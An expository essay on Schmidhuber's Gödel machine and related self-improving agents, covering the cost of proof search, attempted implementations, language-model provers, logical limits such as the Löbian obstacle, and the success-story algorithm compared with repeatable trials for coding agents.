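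A prior can only favour some techniques at the expense of others. If one instruction has a probability of 1/2 at each point and the other 15 share the rest equally, each of those has a probability of 1/30. A 30-instruction technique that uses only disfavoured instructions would then take about 10^50 steps to find, over 100 million times as many as with equal probabilities. The improvement therefore depends on knowing which proofs work on this machine.

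Designers can also supply such knowledge as ready-made theorems or subprograms. Schmidhuber ends his paper by asking which generally useful theorems to add to the axioms so that the searcher need not prove them from scratch. Suppose a library of 48 subprograms enlarges the language from 16 instructions to 64 and shortens the successful technique from 30 instructions to 10. The search again falls to 1.2 × 10^24 steps. If the subprograms were useless, the technique would still need 30 instructions and be far harder to find.

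Finally, the machine can learn from its successes through Schmidhuber's earlier Optimal Ordered Problem Solver. If the first rewrite leaves the searcher in place, the solver stores the technique that led to that rewrite. For later proofs, it spends half its time on techniques that begin with the stored one and half on new techniques, which can also use the stored one as a subprogram. If the next proof needs the stored technique plus five instructions, and again takes 1 million steps to run, the search would need roughly 10^13 steps, including the method's overhead. That is far fewer than a search from scratch would need, but the method helps only after the machine has found its first useful proof.

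### Levin's and Hutter's searches

BIOPS applies universal search, a method that the computer scientist Leonid Levin published in 1973. Levin's method suits problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as finding the prime factors of a large number, which can be checked by multiplying them. It divides computing time among all programs, much as BIOPS divides it among proof techniques, until one produces an answer that passes the check.

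An agent that collects rewards over a lifetime can't use this method directly. To measure a behaviour's full value, it would have to follow that behaviour for the rest of its life, so it could test only one. With a proof, the agent can predict the outcome without living through it, and checking the proof is quick. Schmidhuber therefore searches through proofs instead of behaviours.

Hutter's HSEARCH, published in 2002, goes through proofs in order of length, looking for programs that provably solve a given problem within a provable time limit. Meanwhile, it spends most of its time running the program with the best limit found so far. Its total running time is that of the fastest such program, multiplied by a slowdown factor that the designer can bring as close to 1 as desired, plus a fixed extra time for each type of problem.

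That extra time covers the search for proofs. Schmidhuber writes in his 2006 overview that this time may be huge and that practical applications may not ignore it. HSEARCH may also prove more than its user needs, since even to factor a single number, it looks for a program that provably factors every number.

Hutter's AIXI(t,l) uses proof search in an agent that acts and receives rewards. Before its first action, it examines every proof of up to *L* bits. It keeps the programs of at most *l* bits that use at most *t* steps per action and provably never overestimate their own future reward. Before each action, it runs all of these programs and follows the one with the highest estimate.

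According to Schmidhuber, the set-up takes on the order of L × 2^L steps, and each action takes on the order of t × 2^l. If proofs can be up to L = 100 bits long, the set-up takes about 1.3 × 10^32 steps, or 4 million years at 10^18 steps per second. A hundred bits is only about a dozen typed characters, which is too short for any interesting proof.

### Can the machine shrink its own constants?

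Schmidhuber estimates that the constants in Levin's and Hutter's methods are typically far greater than 10^1000. He argues that these methods cannot reduce them because their search procedures cannot change. A Gödel machine could in principle prove that a faster searcher is worth installing, and once it makes that rewrite, the limits of the initial search may no longer matter.

However, the machine can't use the faster searcher to find the proof that justifies installing it. It has to find its first target theorem with the original BIOPS and incur the full slowdown factor of 1/P(w). If the easiest useful rewrite needs the 30-instruction technique, the machine has to search for about 10^42 steps to find it. Schmidhuber supposes that a useful rewrite will come after some initial fraction of the machine's lifetime, but he doesn't estimate how large that fraction is.

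His argument is stronger where useful rewrites have short proofs. In his example, a machine starts with AIXI(t,l) as its solver, in a world where it earns the maximum reward by repeatedly pressing a lever. With suitable axioms, a short proof shows that the machine should abandon the long set-up and start pressing. If 10 instructions were enough for such a proof, the computer in the table would find it in about a second. A machine might then improve through many easy rewrites, each making the next one faster to find.

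Whether this works depends on what the early rewrites improve. Pressing the lever earns more reward but leaves the search as slow as before. A rewrite that doubles the searcher's speed helps, but the 30-instruction search would need 56 such doublings to come down to a year.

Some improvements to the search are easy to justify but save little time. For example, the searcher could skip any technique that doesn't contain check(), since such a technique can never start a switch and running it gains almost nothing. But with 16 equally likely instructions, only about 14% of 30-instruction sequences lack check(), so skipping them would save about a seventh of the time spent on sequences of that length.

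A better prior could remove most of the search time, as the step from 1/16 to 1/4 shows. But a new prior changes the searcher, and such a change is hard to justify in advance. Schmidhuber gives no example of a proof that justifies one for a realistic machine. He is right in principle that the constants can shrink, but this does not show that a machine would ever manage to shrink them.

He also addresses the objection that automated theorem proving is very hard and that programs of the time needed human help at crucial points. He replies that important proofs, such as that of the four colour theorem, increasingly depend on computers, and that traditional provers do not use his search method. He adds that humans face the same fundamental limits.

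The four colour theorem, about how many colours a map needs, is weak evidence that unaided search can work, because mathematicians devised the strategy and used the computer to work through a very large number of cases. Humans face the same limits on what is provable, but their training gives them a much better prior than one that treats 16 instructions as equally likely.

### Attempts to build a Gödel machine

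Steunebrink and Schmidhuber worked out a more practical design in a short paper in the conference volume *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011). They had built a virtual machine, a program that imitates a computer, for a new language whose programs can inspect and change themselves. They planned to run the solver, searcher and scheduler in this language.

They also restated the target theorem. The original version adds up rewards over all future time steps. The new one uses a continuation, an explicit description of what a program will do next, such as "run A, then run C if B is true and D otherwise". The expected utility of a continuation is the reward in the current state plus the expected utility of what remains after the next instruction. Most instructions bring no reward, so most terms in this sum are zero. The theorem now compares two continuations,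 one that waits until time *t* and then runs *switchprog*, and one that carries on.

Steunebrink and Schmidhuber describe two ways to look for a proof. The machine can derive theorems from the axioms until one matches the target. Or it can start with a candidate change, such as an optimisation that ordinary compilers already use, and choose when to switch to it. It then runs a copy of its state with and without the switch until it can show which is better or runs out of time.

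Starting the search from compiler optimisations is like using a better prior, because it draws on what programmers already know about useful changes. Simulation alone will rarely show whether a change is worth making, because simulating the machine's future both with and without the change would take longer than its remaining lifetime. The machine still needs a proof about the part it cannot simulate.

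In the same paper they call it harmless to add a proof searcher to an existing program. Until the first rewrite, they say, the searcher will do little but use a fixed share of processing time, say 50%, and a computer twice as fast makes up for the loss. But the owner has to buy the faster computer at the start, and benefits only if the searcher finds a proof. In the 30-instruction example, a searcher with half the processing time would need about 8 × 10^16 years.

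The design was still far from complete. Steunebrink and Schmidhuber eventually wanted a version in assembly language, the readable form of a processor's own instructions, so that it could work with any compiled program. For that they needed axioms covering the processor's whole instruction set. They followed this work with a chapter, "Towards an Actual Gödel Machine Implementation", in Wang and Goertzel's *Theoretical Foundations of Artificial General Intelligence* (2012). Its section headings mention the theory of self-reflective systems, nested interpreters and a functional self-reflective system, but not proof search.

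By October 2013 the platform was more advanced than the prover. Steunebrink told Muehlhauser that Sleight could translate programs written in Scheme and run several processes that inspected and changed one another. A process could easily cripple itself, but it could not crash the virtual machine. He described the Gödel machine itself as ongoing work.

Steunebrink was not very optimistic that anyone could program a Gödel machine, start it and wait. He was also working on AERA, a system meant to grow from a small initial program, and he expected people would have to test and correct such systems as they grew.

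### Provers that use language models

Language models can supply the better prior that BIOPS lacks. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, given the text so far, and it can do the same for the next step of a proof. If it gives each correct step a probability of 50%, it will write a particular 30-step proof about once in a billion attempts. At 90% per step, it will do so about once in 24 attempts. A separate checker rejects invalid proofs, so the model's mistakes only slow the search.

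Many of these provers write in Lean, a formal language with a small program that checks every step. In July 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof proved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, taking up to three days on some of them. In 2025 ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle each produced Lean proofs of five of that year's six problems. These results show that provers in 2026 can do at least this much, and that the old objection about human help at crucial points no longer holds for problems of this kind.

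A Gödel machine could use such a prover, because the Global Optimality Theorem and the protection against invalid steps hold for any initial searcher. The amount of computation needed to search for proofs is therefore a weaker objection to the design than it was in 2003.

The olympiad results, however, are about finding a proof after someone has stated the theorem. People translated the 2024 problems into Lean by hand before AlphaProof started, and Lean's library already defined the numbers and functions involved. A Gödel machine starts with the general form of its target theorem, but it must also find a promising rewrite, choose when to switch to it, and have axioms that imply switching is better than not switching.

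Part of this work is straightforward for the sorting program. The statement "The candidate returns the same entries in the right order" can be used in a proof, because the program, the entries and the order all have exact definitions. We don't yet have the axioms about coding agents that we would need to use a statement like "This extra tool will help a coding agent to solve more tasks."

A language model would generally find proofs with much less computation, but it would also make it harder to prove an upper bound on what the machine could gain by waiting, which is part of the target theorem. BIOPS tries proof techniques in a known order, and a proof of the bound can use that order. If the searcher were a language model with billions of weights, the proof would have to bound the value of any rewrite the model might suggest later.

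## Improvements that cannot be proved

With unlimited computing power, a Gödel machine would find every proof that its axioms allow, however long. It would still miss some good rewrites, because some true statements have no proof from the axioms. If a rewrite keeps the proof searcher, the machine also has to justify relying on proofs it has not yet found, and logic limits how far it can do that. The axioms may also be false, or they may leave out the facts that decide whether a rewrite helps.

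### True statements without proofs

In 1931 Gödel proved two theorems about any consistent set of axioms that includes ordinary arithmetic and that a program could list. The first is that some statements can be neither proved nor disproved from the axioms. The second is that the consistency of the axioms cannot be proved from the axioms themselves.

A Gödel machine's axioms include arithmetic, so both theorems apply to it. Suppose its current program will earn 10 points over the rest of its life, and a candidate would earn 20. The candidate also contains a useless routine that goes through all proofs from the machine's axioms one by one and loses 100 points if it ever reaches a contradiction. If the axioms are consistent, the routine does no harm and the candidate is better. But to prove the target theorem, the machine would have to prove that the routine never reaches a contradiction, which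 amounts to proving that its axioms are consistent. It cannot do this, so it keeps the worse program.

Schmidhuber accepts that a Gödel machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove, even with unlimited resources. He adds that for some environments and utility functions, it never proves any target theorem. In these cases the machine misses an improvement but installs nothing harmful.

### No general test for better programs

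Rice's theorem, published by Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, concerns properties of a program's behaviour, meaning which output it gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

No algorithm can recognise all correct sorting programs. This follows from Alan Turing's proof that no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone did have an algorithm that recognised all correct sorting programs. To test whether a program Q stops, they could write a new program that runs Q and then sorts the list it is given. The new program sorts correctly if Q stops and produces nothing if Q runs forever, so they could use the algorithm to find out whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

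Rice's theorem rules out a general algorithm that could judge which of any two programs is better. It still allows proofs about particular programs, such as the many textbook proofs that a sorting routine works. A Gödel machine does not need a general algorithm of this kind, because it can skip any candidate whose value it cannot determine.

Schmidhuber's main reply is that the theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, while a Gödel machine deals with a limited number of events in a limited life. If it has a billion steps left, it only matters whether Q stops within a billion steps, and running Q that long would settle the question. The same reply covers the routine that looks for contradictions. Because the routine can check only a limited number of proofs in a billion steps, a proof that none of them ends in a contradiction exists. But the direct way to find that proof is to check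 them all, which would take about as long as the rest of the machine's life.

Schmidhuber's point that humans face the same limits is less convincing here, because programmers constantly adopt changes they have tested but not proved to be improvements. The machine's acceptance rule restricts it to provable improvements, and people do not follow that rule.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, argues that restricting the problem to finite systems does not, in general, remove the limits on proof. He uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. For any program, one can write a logical statement that describes a complete run that halts, and some finite structure satisfies this statement exactly when the program halts. No procedure can therefore list all the statements that hold in every finite structure,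 so a verifier can't certify every safe design across all possible sizes of hardware.

However, a Gödel machine with a fixed memory needs proofs only about itself. Gumbau Mezquita agrees that a verifier could in principle determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe, though this might be impractical. His argument is stronger if the machine adds to its own hardware and nobody can say in advance how large it will become.

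Gumbau Mezquita also proves that no algorithm can decide, for every self-modifying system, whether a safety property that holds now will survive the next change. He concludes that only systems whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate of safety. Yet a system could keep changing and stay certified if it refused every change that came without a proof of safety, though it would also refuse some harmless changes. He treats such schemes as containment that gives up some generality, so his conclusion depends heavily on his definition of a general system, which includes open-ended self-modification. His paper is a single-author preprint that relies mainly on well-established theorems, so its definitions are more open to dispute than its mathematics.

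In their preprint on introspection, Zhang and colleagues likewise claim that improvement is undecidable in general. Even if that is true, a machine may be able to prove that one particular rewrite is an improvement.

### Approving a successor in advance

If a rewrite keeps the proof searcher, the successor will act on its own proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the difficulty this creates in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares, two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, derived it for a simple agent that closely resembles a Gödel machine.

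One proposed agent has a default action for every situation. A part of the agent called the suggester can propose a different action, but must prove that this action has at least as high an expected utility as the default. If the agent finds the proof valid, it takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the default. Anyone who believes that the axioms prove only true statements can see that this agent does at least as well as its default.

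Now suppose the suggester proposes replacing the agent with a successor of the same design, which uses the same axioms, T. The agent has to prove that the successor will do at least as well as the successor's own default. It can't simply examine the successor's choices one by one, because these may depend on proofs that nobody has found yet. The natural argument has three steps:

1. The successor will either take its default action or take an action for which it has a proof.
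2. If it takes the default, it does exactly as well as the default.
3. If it has a proof that another action is at least as good, then that action really is at least as good, because whatever T proves is true.

The first step follows from the successor's code, and the second is obvious. For the third, the agent must prove within T that "if T proves φ, then φ" holds for every statement φ about the value of an action. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T can prove this for a given φ only if it already proves φ itself. His theorem follows from Gödel's result about consistency:

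1. Suppose T proves "if T proves φ, then φ".
2. Add to T the assumption that φ is false, and call the enlarged system T*. In T* it follows that T does not prove φ.
3. A contradiction in T* would mean that T proves φ, since a mathematician can prove φ by assuming that it is false and deriving a contradiction. By showing that T does not prove φ, T* therefore shows that T* itself is consistent.
4. According to Gödel, a system of this kind that proves its own consistency must be inconsistent. So T* is inconsistent.
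5. A contradiction therefore follows from T and the assumption that φ is false, which means that T proves φ.

If T could prove the third step of the agent's argument, it would also prove that every possible action, even the most harmful, is at least as good as the successor's default. Fallenstein and Soares point out that the default would then be the worst of all policies. No sensible set of axioms should imply this, so the argument fails. This failure, known as the Löbian obstacle, arises even though the successor uses the same axioms on which the agent already acts.

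As an agent's successor becomes more capable, it becomes less realistic for the agent to predict exactly what the successor would do and judge those actions directly. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares therefore discuss how an agent could reason reliably about future versions far more intelligent than itself.

### The procrastination paradox

Designers could try to avoid the obstacle by adding an axiom that everything provable from the axioms, including this one, is true. They can write such an axiom, but by Löb's theorem it makes the system inconsistent. Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox, also from 2013, shows how this kind of trust can lead to a bad decision.

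Suppose an agent's goal is to press a button, and it doesn't care when. At each step it can press the button, or do nothing and face the same choice again with its code unchanged. If it does nothing now, then at the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that it will press it later. If whatever it proves is true, the button gets pressed in both cases, so the agent concludes that it can safely wait. The same argument works at every later step, so the agent never presses the button.

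With ordinary axioms, such as the standard axioms of set theory, the agent can't assume that its future proofs will be right. It therefore can't justify waiting, and it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that a good solution to the Löbian obstacle must not bring this paradox back. They add that the problem also arises outside formal proofs. Paul Christiano and colleagues had designed a system that used probabilities to get round the obstacle, and it had almost the same paradox.

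If a Gödel machine has a known lifetime, the argument for waiting fails at its last step, because there is no later step to rely on. But an axiom of unlimited self-trust would still make the machine's axioms inconsistent, and the machine could then prove that any rewrite is useful.

### How far the obstacle affects a Gödel machine

Before a Gödel machine switches to a new program, it must prove that switching has higher utility than carrying on unchanged. Fallenstein and Soares argue that the obstacle affects both sides of this comparison. If the new program keeps a proof searcher with the same axioms, the machine has no general proof that the program's later rewrites will be good. The utility of carrying on is also hard to bound, because the unchanged machine acts on proofs too. The machine cannot prove that its axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, it could later prove anything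 and might install an excellent program by luck. Unless it can rule this out, it cannot prove that switching now is better.

The Global Optimality Theorem still holds, because it covers only rewrites whose target theorem the machine has proved. But a beneficial rewrite may have no such proof. Schmidhuber's claim that one proof covers all later self-modifications also seems less reassuring, because the need to cover them all makes the proof hard to obtain.

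The argument of Fallenstein and Soares does not hold for every rewrite. In Schmidhuber's lever example, a candidate could abandon the unrewarded set-up phase and do nothing except press the lever. No program can earn more, and a machine that delays the switch loses presses. The target theorem therefore follows without any assumption about what the old searcher might prove later, and it would hold even if the axioms were inconsistent. A rewrite can also avoid the obstacle if the machine can prove that the old and new versions would make the same later changes, with the same effects on reward.

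A rewrite is hardest to prove useful when its value depends on the quality of later proofs. Rewrites that improve the proof searcher are usually of this kind, and a Gödel machine needs them to get better at improving itself.

### Partial solutions and their costs

One solution is for each successor to use weaker axioms. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff start from standard set theory, T₀. They form T₁ by adding the axiom that everything T₀ proves is true, T₂ by adding the same axiom about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₇ can justify a successor that uses T₆, but after seven rewrites it uses T₀ and can't justify another successor in this way.

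This drawback may be acceptable for a machine with a finite life. If it has a billion steps left and every rewrite takes at least a million, it can make at most 1,000 rewrites, so it could start with T₁₀₀₀. But this solves the problem only on the left side of the target theorem, because the unchanged machine on the right side still uses T₁₀₀₀, and T₁₀₀₀ cannot prove its own consistency.

Another solution limits what the agent trusts its successor to prove. Fallenstein found an infinite sequence of theories in which each one can prove that the next is right about statements that some condition holds at every step, where a program can check the condition for any given step. "At no step does the AI destroy the world" has this form if the environment is computable. "The agent will press the button at some step" does not, so this limited trust does not justify putting off pressing the button.

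Because the sequence never ends, an agent can use it to justify any number of rewrites. Fallenstein and Soares describe a version for agents that value later rewards less, so that the total possible reward stays finite. The agent must prove that, at every future point, the rewards earned by then from the proposed action, plus the most the agent could still earn, are at least equal to the rewards the default would have earned by then. This works only if a program can calculate the rewards and the weights given to them. Fallenstein and Soares still consider a fully satisfying solution an open problem, and they could not apply their method to the Gödel machine itself.

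Schmidhuber does not discuss a further possibility, which depends on the machine having a limited life. A machine that will stop at a known time can only write proofs up to some length, say *n* symbols. For any particular statement φ, T can prove "if φ has a proof of at most *n* symbols, then φ". If such a proof exists, T proves φ directly, and if not, T can establish this by checking every text of up to *n* symbols. Löb's theorem does not prevent this, because the statement covers only proofs of limited length. But to check this directly, the machine would have to go through every proof its successor could ever write, which leaves little reason to build the successor. Shorter proofs of such bounded statements may exist, so the machine might be able to avoid this exhaustive check.

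Other solutions depend on the environment or on a different way of reasoning. *Tiling agents in causal graphs* (Soares, 2014) showed that certain proof-based agents can justify successors like themselves when the environment is a network of causes and effects with a particular structure. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, 2025) sketches similar results for agents that maximise expected utility, building on Stuart Armstrong's observation that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. A Gödel machine also maximises expected utility, but it must formally prove that a rewrite raises expected utility, so it would have to change its acceptance rule to benefit from this.

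### Consistent axioms can still be false

Schmidhuber's optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but its guarantee requires something closer to soundness, which means that everything the axioms prove is true. Every sound system is consistent, but a consistent system can prove false statements. For example, the axioms could include the false claim that a processor does each multiplication in one step, when it takes three, and still be consistent.

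Axioms can also be false in a purely mathematical way. Let T again be a consistent set of axioms that includes arithmetic. Because T can't prove its own consistency, it stays consistent when the statement "a contradiction follows from T" is added as an axiom, even though that statement is false.

Suppose a Gödel machine with no fixed limit on its lifetime uses this enlarged system. Its current program will earn 10 points in total. A candidate program would only search for a contradiction in T, and would earn 100 points for finding one. The machine can prove that the candidate will find one, and therefore that switching is better. It installs the candidate, which searches forever and earns nothing.

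Schmidhuber's proof of the optimality theorem overlooks the possibility that the axioms are consistent but false. Consistency prevents the machine from proving both a statement and its opposite, but the machine can still prove a false statement. With consistent axioms, the theorem guarantees only that switching is better in every situation that fits the axioms, and the machine's actual situation may not be one of them.

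A known, finite lifetime removes part of the problem. If the axioms describe the hardware and environment correctly and completely, and a program can calculate both expected utilities, then the axioms imply the correct result. A consistent system can't also prove the opposite. In the example, the machine could prove that the candidate finds no contradiction before time runs out. The mathematics then requires only consistency, but the description of the machine and its surroundings could still be false or incomplete.

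A false description can also make the machine's theorems inconsistent while it is running. Suppose an axiom implies that three bits of memory will be 010 at a certain step, but a hardware fault changes them to 011. The instruction state2theorem may then add a theorem that contradicts the axiom. In ordinary logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, so the machine could prove the target theorem for any candidate, including one that erases its solver. The axioms must therefore stay consistent with everything the machine will observe, as well as with one another.

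With the probabilistic hardware axioms that Schmidhuber suggests, an unexpected reading does not make the machine's axioms inconsistent. If they give a reading of 010 a probability of 99.9%, a reading of 011 is unlikely but does not contradict them. The machine can still choose badly if the probabilities are wrong.

Because of Löb's theorem, a Gödel machine can't prove in general that its own axioms are sound, so its designers have to judge this from outside. The same applies to the self-improving programs that Zhang and colleagues construct in their paper on introspection. They claim that these programs make rewrites equivalent to a Gödel machine's, and that the optimality guarantee therefore applies to them too. If so, that guarantee still depends on the axioms being true.

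### Axioms that nobody has written

For coding agents, the most immediate difficulty is that nobody knows which axioms to write. For example, the testing tool from the Darwin Gödel Machine paper suits one set-up but may confuse the agent in another.

Suppose an agent solves 50 out of 100 tasks in either set-up without the tool. With the tool, it solves 60 in the first and 35 in the second. Adding the tool helps only if more than 60% of future tasks come from the first set-up. If the axioms contain no information about this share, the machine can prove neither that the tool helps nor that it does harm.

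A language model's output probabilities can be calculated from its weights and input by ordinary arithmetic. With unlimited computing power, a machine that had the weights could calculate how often the model would solve any given task with and without a tool. It would still lack information about which tasks users would send and what they would accept as a solution. If the model ran on another company's servers, the machine might not have access to the weights either, and the company could replace the model at any time.

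With realistic computing power, the machine would also need a shorter way to predict the model's behaviour, such as a rule about which kinds of tool help on which kinds of task. Nobody has a rule like this that is reliable enough to serve as an axiom.

Extracting the missing information from program code is not a general solution. In *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents*, Lu (2026) studies an agent that learns a rule from a teacher and must determine when it can safely do without the teacher. In one example, the agent is given that the rule selects some of the last three binary digits of a number and outputs 1 if an odd number of the selected digits are 1. The teacher's rule selects the last two. If the agent asks about 3, 5 and 6, the teacher answers 0, 1 and 1, but a rule that selects only the third digit from the end would give the same answers. If the agent asks about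 1 instead of 6, only the teacher's rule fits, and the agent can work out the correct answer for every number.

The agent can be certain only because somebody told it in advance what kind of rule to expect. Lu proves that no general method can produce a correct specification of this sort from arbitrary programs, even when there are only two to tell apart. The specification would have to list enough inputs to reveal any difference between them. A search for a difference is certain to succeed if someone guarantees that the programs differ, but it never ends if they always agree. No general method can detect that two programs always agree.

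Lu also ran simulations in which informative inputs were rare. When the agent asked only about inputs that arrived at random, it could prove that its rule was correct in less than 5% of 600 trials. When it had the specification and could choose its own inputs, it could prove this in every trial. When it had to show only that its error rate was probably no higher than 2%, it could do without the teacher in about 91% of trials.

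Lu's paper is a preprint, but the proof assistant Lean has checked a central step of the impossibility argument. The results assume a teacher that never makes a mistake. The impossibility applies only to methods that must work for all programs, so a designer may well be able to prove a specification for one particular program. Lu says the results do not limit practical improvement.

Schmidhuber answers doubts about an uncertain world by arguing that a Gödel machine can have axioms about probability, and that machine learning researchers already prove many theorems about uncertain environments. For example, the designer of the coding agent could assign a prior probability to each possible share of tasks that come from the first set-up. The machine could then calculate whether to add the tool, but the quality of its answer would depend on the quality of the prior.

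The machine could also use evidence. Suppose state2theorem records that 80 of the last 100 tasks came from the first set-up. The machine can't infer anything about future tasks from this record without a further axiom, such as one stating that all tasks are independent draws from the same unchanging source. With that axiom, it can prove that if the true share were 60% or less, such a sample would occur less than once in 10,000 times. Given a prior as well, it might be able to prove that adding the tool raises expected utility. Most of the support for the change would then come from the 100 recorded tasks, and the proof would depend on an assumption about future tasks that the machine cannot prove.

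## Measurement in place of proof: the success-story algorithm and STOP

The success-story algorithm, which undoes changes that do not speed up reward, is almost a decade older than the Gödel machine. *On Learning How to Learn Learning Strategies* (Schmidhuber, 1994) described an early version in a program that at first altered itself almost at random. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) gave a more general version and tested it on mazes and arithmetic.

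STOP, from 2023, measures its changes under much easier conditions than the learners of the 1990s, which had one continuous run and could never return to an earlier moment. STOP can repeat the same test from the same starting point as often as the budget allows.

### The success-story criterion

The success-story algorithm applies to any learner that can modify part of itself, called its policy. In the experiments, the policy was a table of probabilities for choosing each instruction. Before the learner changes an entry, it saves the old value on a stack, a store from which it can remove only the latest item. From time to time it evaluates its changes. If they pass, it adds a tag to the stack recording the current time and the total reward so far.

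Let *R*(*t*) be the total reward from the start of life to the present time *t*, and let *t*₁, *t*₂ and so on be the times on the tags that remain on the stack, from oldest to newest. After each evaluation, the surviving changes satisfy this criterion:

R(t)/t < (R(t) − R(t₁))/(t − t₁) < (R(t) − R(t₂))/(t − t₂) < …

Each fraction is an average reward per unit of time. The first covers the whole life, the second covers the period since the oldest tag, and so on. The average since each surviving change must therefore be higher than the average since the one before it.

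The learner enforces the criterion as follows:

1. It calculates the average reward per step since the newest tag and since the tag below it. If there is no tag below, it uses the average over its whole life.
2. If the average since the newest tag is higher, it adds a new tag and carries on.
3. Otherwise it restores all the values it has saved since the newest tag, removes that tag and goes back to step 1.

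The success-story algorithm needs to compare only the two newest tags because earlier evaluations have already ordered the rest. If the learner makes several changes between two tags, the algorithm keeps or undoes them as a group.

### Three changes

Suppose a learner makes change A just after step 100, B just after step 200 and C just after step 300, with an evaluation before each change. It earns 10 points in the first 100 steps, 20 in the next 100 and 30 in the 100 after that. At step 300 it has averaged 30 points per 100 steps since B, 25 since A and 20 since the start, so it keeps both A and B. The result of the evaluation at step 400 depends on how much it earns after C. The table gives the averages in points per 100 steps.

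| Points earned from step 300 to 400 | Whole life | Since A | Since B | Since C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25 | 30 | 35 | 40 | All three stay |
| 20 | 20 | 23.3 | 25 | 20 | The learner undoes C |
| 5 | 16.3 | 18.3 | 17.5 | 5 | The learner undoes C, then B |

In the last row, the learner undoes B even though the learner's reward was highest in the 100 steps when B was new. The low reward after C counts against B too, because it came after both. The learner has never seen what reward it would have received in those steps with B but without C, so it can't tell whether B or C caused the low reward.

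An advantage of this way of counting is that a change gets credit for later changes it makes possible. Suppose B earns only 10 points in its first 100 steps but makes C possible, which then earns 60 in the next 100. If the learner evaluates B at step 300, the average is 10 points per 100 steps since B and 15 since A, so it undoes B before C can follow. If it waits until step 400, the average is 35 points per 100 steps since B, 30 since A and 25 over its whole life, so it keeps B and C.

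The result can therefore depend on when the learner evaluates its changes. Schmidhuber and colleagues see no good general way to choose these times, because nobody knows in advance how long a reward will take to arrive. In one of their designs, the learner chooses them itself, using an instruction that ends a series of changes and sets how many more non-zero rewards must arrive before the next evaluation. The learner can therefore delay the evaluation of a change, even a bad one. But it can't alter the rule for undoing changes, which Schmidhuber had already made unmodifiable in the 1994 design.

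### Most changes did not survive

In one experiment, Schmidhuber and colleagues gave a learner a maze of 23 by 23 squares with seven goals at increasing distances from the start. The learner first had to reach the four nearest goals ten times, then the nearest five, then six, and finally all seven. It looked for a route with Levin's universal search, the method behind BIOPS, and after each success it raised the probabilities of the instructions it had just used.

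The learner needed 873,000 steps for the whole series with the success-story algorithm and 1.82 million without it. By the end, the learner with the algorithm had 63 policy changes still in force, compared with 996 for the learner that never undid any. The researchers tuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each change, separately for the two versions. Many learning rates failed completely without the algorithm, so undoing changes also made the learner less sensitive to this setting.

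The shortest program for the sixth goal differs from the shortest one for the fifth only in its last instruction, a jump back to an earlier line. After the fifth goal, however, the learner had made a different last instruction very probable, so it seldom tried a jump there. As time passed without a new reward, its average reward since the latest changes fell, and the success-story algorithm undid changes until jumps became more likely again. The algorithm could correct the learner's excessive adaptation to the fifth goal because it kept measuring reward during work on the sixth.

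In another experiment, the learner had to assemble its own learning procedure from simple instructions, one of which raised probabilities in the policy. It had to compute increasingly difficult functions, from x + y to (x + y − z)⁸. The researchers estimate that random search would need about 10^17 trials to solve the last of these, but the learner computed it almost perfectly after about 10^8. It carried out about 500,000 self-modifications, of which about 200 were still in force at the end. It made the self-modifying instruction much more frequent soon after the start, and rarer again when there was little left to learn.

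The success-story algorithm explains only part of the learner's billionfold speed advantage over random search. The researchers started with easy functions and added harder ones only as the learner improved, while the estimate for random search assumes a direct attempt at the hardest function. The maze experiment is better evidence for the algorithm because it compares the same learner with and without it.

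Even there, the criterion establishes only that reward came in faster after each surviving change, not that the change was the cause. If the environment starts giving more reward whatever the learner does, a useless change will look like an improvement. If rewards shrink whatever the learner does, even good changes will fail the test, and Schmidhuber and colleagues accept that their algorithm makes little sense in such an environment. Between evaluations, the learner also has to assume that what has been useful so far will stay useful. They don't guarantee how fast the learner will improve, or that it will ever find the best policy.

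### A single life

Schmidhuber wrote in 1994 that "life is one-way". In general, nobody can reset the environment, so he rejected the usual assumption that a learner can repeat a training exercise under identical conditions. Undoing a change restores the old policy but does not recover the time spent on the new one or the reward the learner missed meanwhile. At each evaluation, the learner's only evidence about a change is how much reward it has received since making it.

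Schmidhuber argued for proof in 2003 partly because measuring the full value of one behaviour can take an agent's whole lifetime. Even shorter tests may take too long. For example, if a robot will run for a million steps and a policy's full effect appears only after 100,000, testing ten policies leaves no time to use the best one.

Some tests also do damage that the robot cannot undo. The petrol-seeking robot in Schmidhuber's example dies if it falls off a cliff, so if it tries a policy of driving close to the edge, it may never reach the next evaluation. The success-story algorithm keeps its tests short by judging each change on the reward so far, so it can miss delayed effects. It still has to try each change before judging it.

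A proof was meant to avoid both problems, but it saves time only if the machine can find it faster than it could run the test. The calculations for BIOPS showed how long the search for a proof can take.

### Trials that can be repeated

A coding agent is different because its scaffold is a folder of files. Researchers can copy the folder, edit the copy, run it on a clean machine and give it a programming task with a known scoring method. Afterwards they can delete everything and start again. The test may take seconds or hours, but it doesn't damage the original agent or reduce its reward.

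If the learner with changes A, B and C were a coding agent, researchers could run one copy with A, another with A and B, and a third with all three. Giving every copy the same tasks would prevent a run of easy ones from favouring any of them. In the case shown in the last row of the table, the researchers would probably find that C did the damage, and they would keep B. They could also repeat every trial to reduce the effect of chance, since a language model can give different answers to the same request. Running four times as many trials would halve the typical error.

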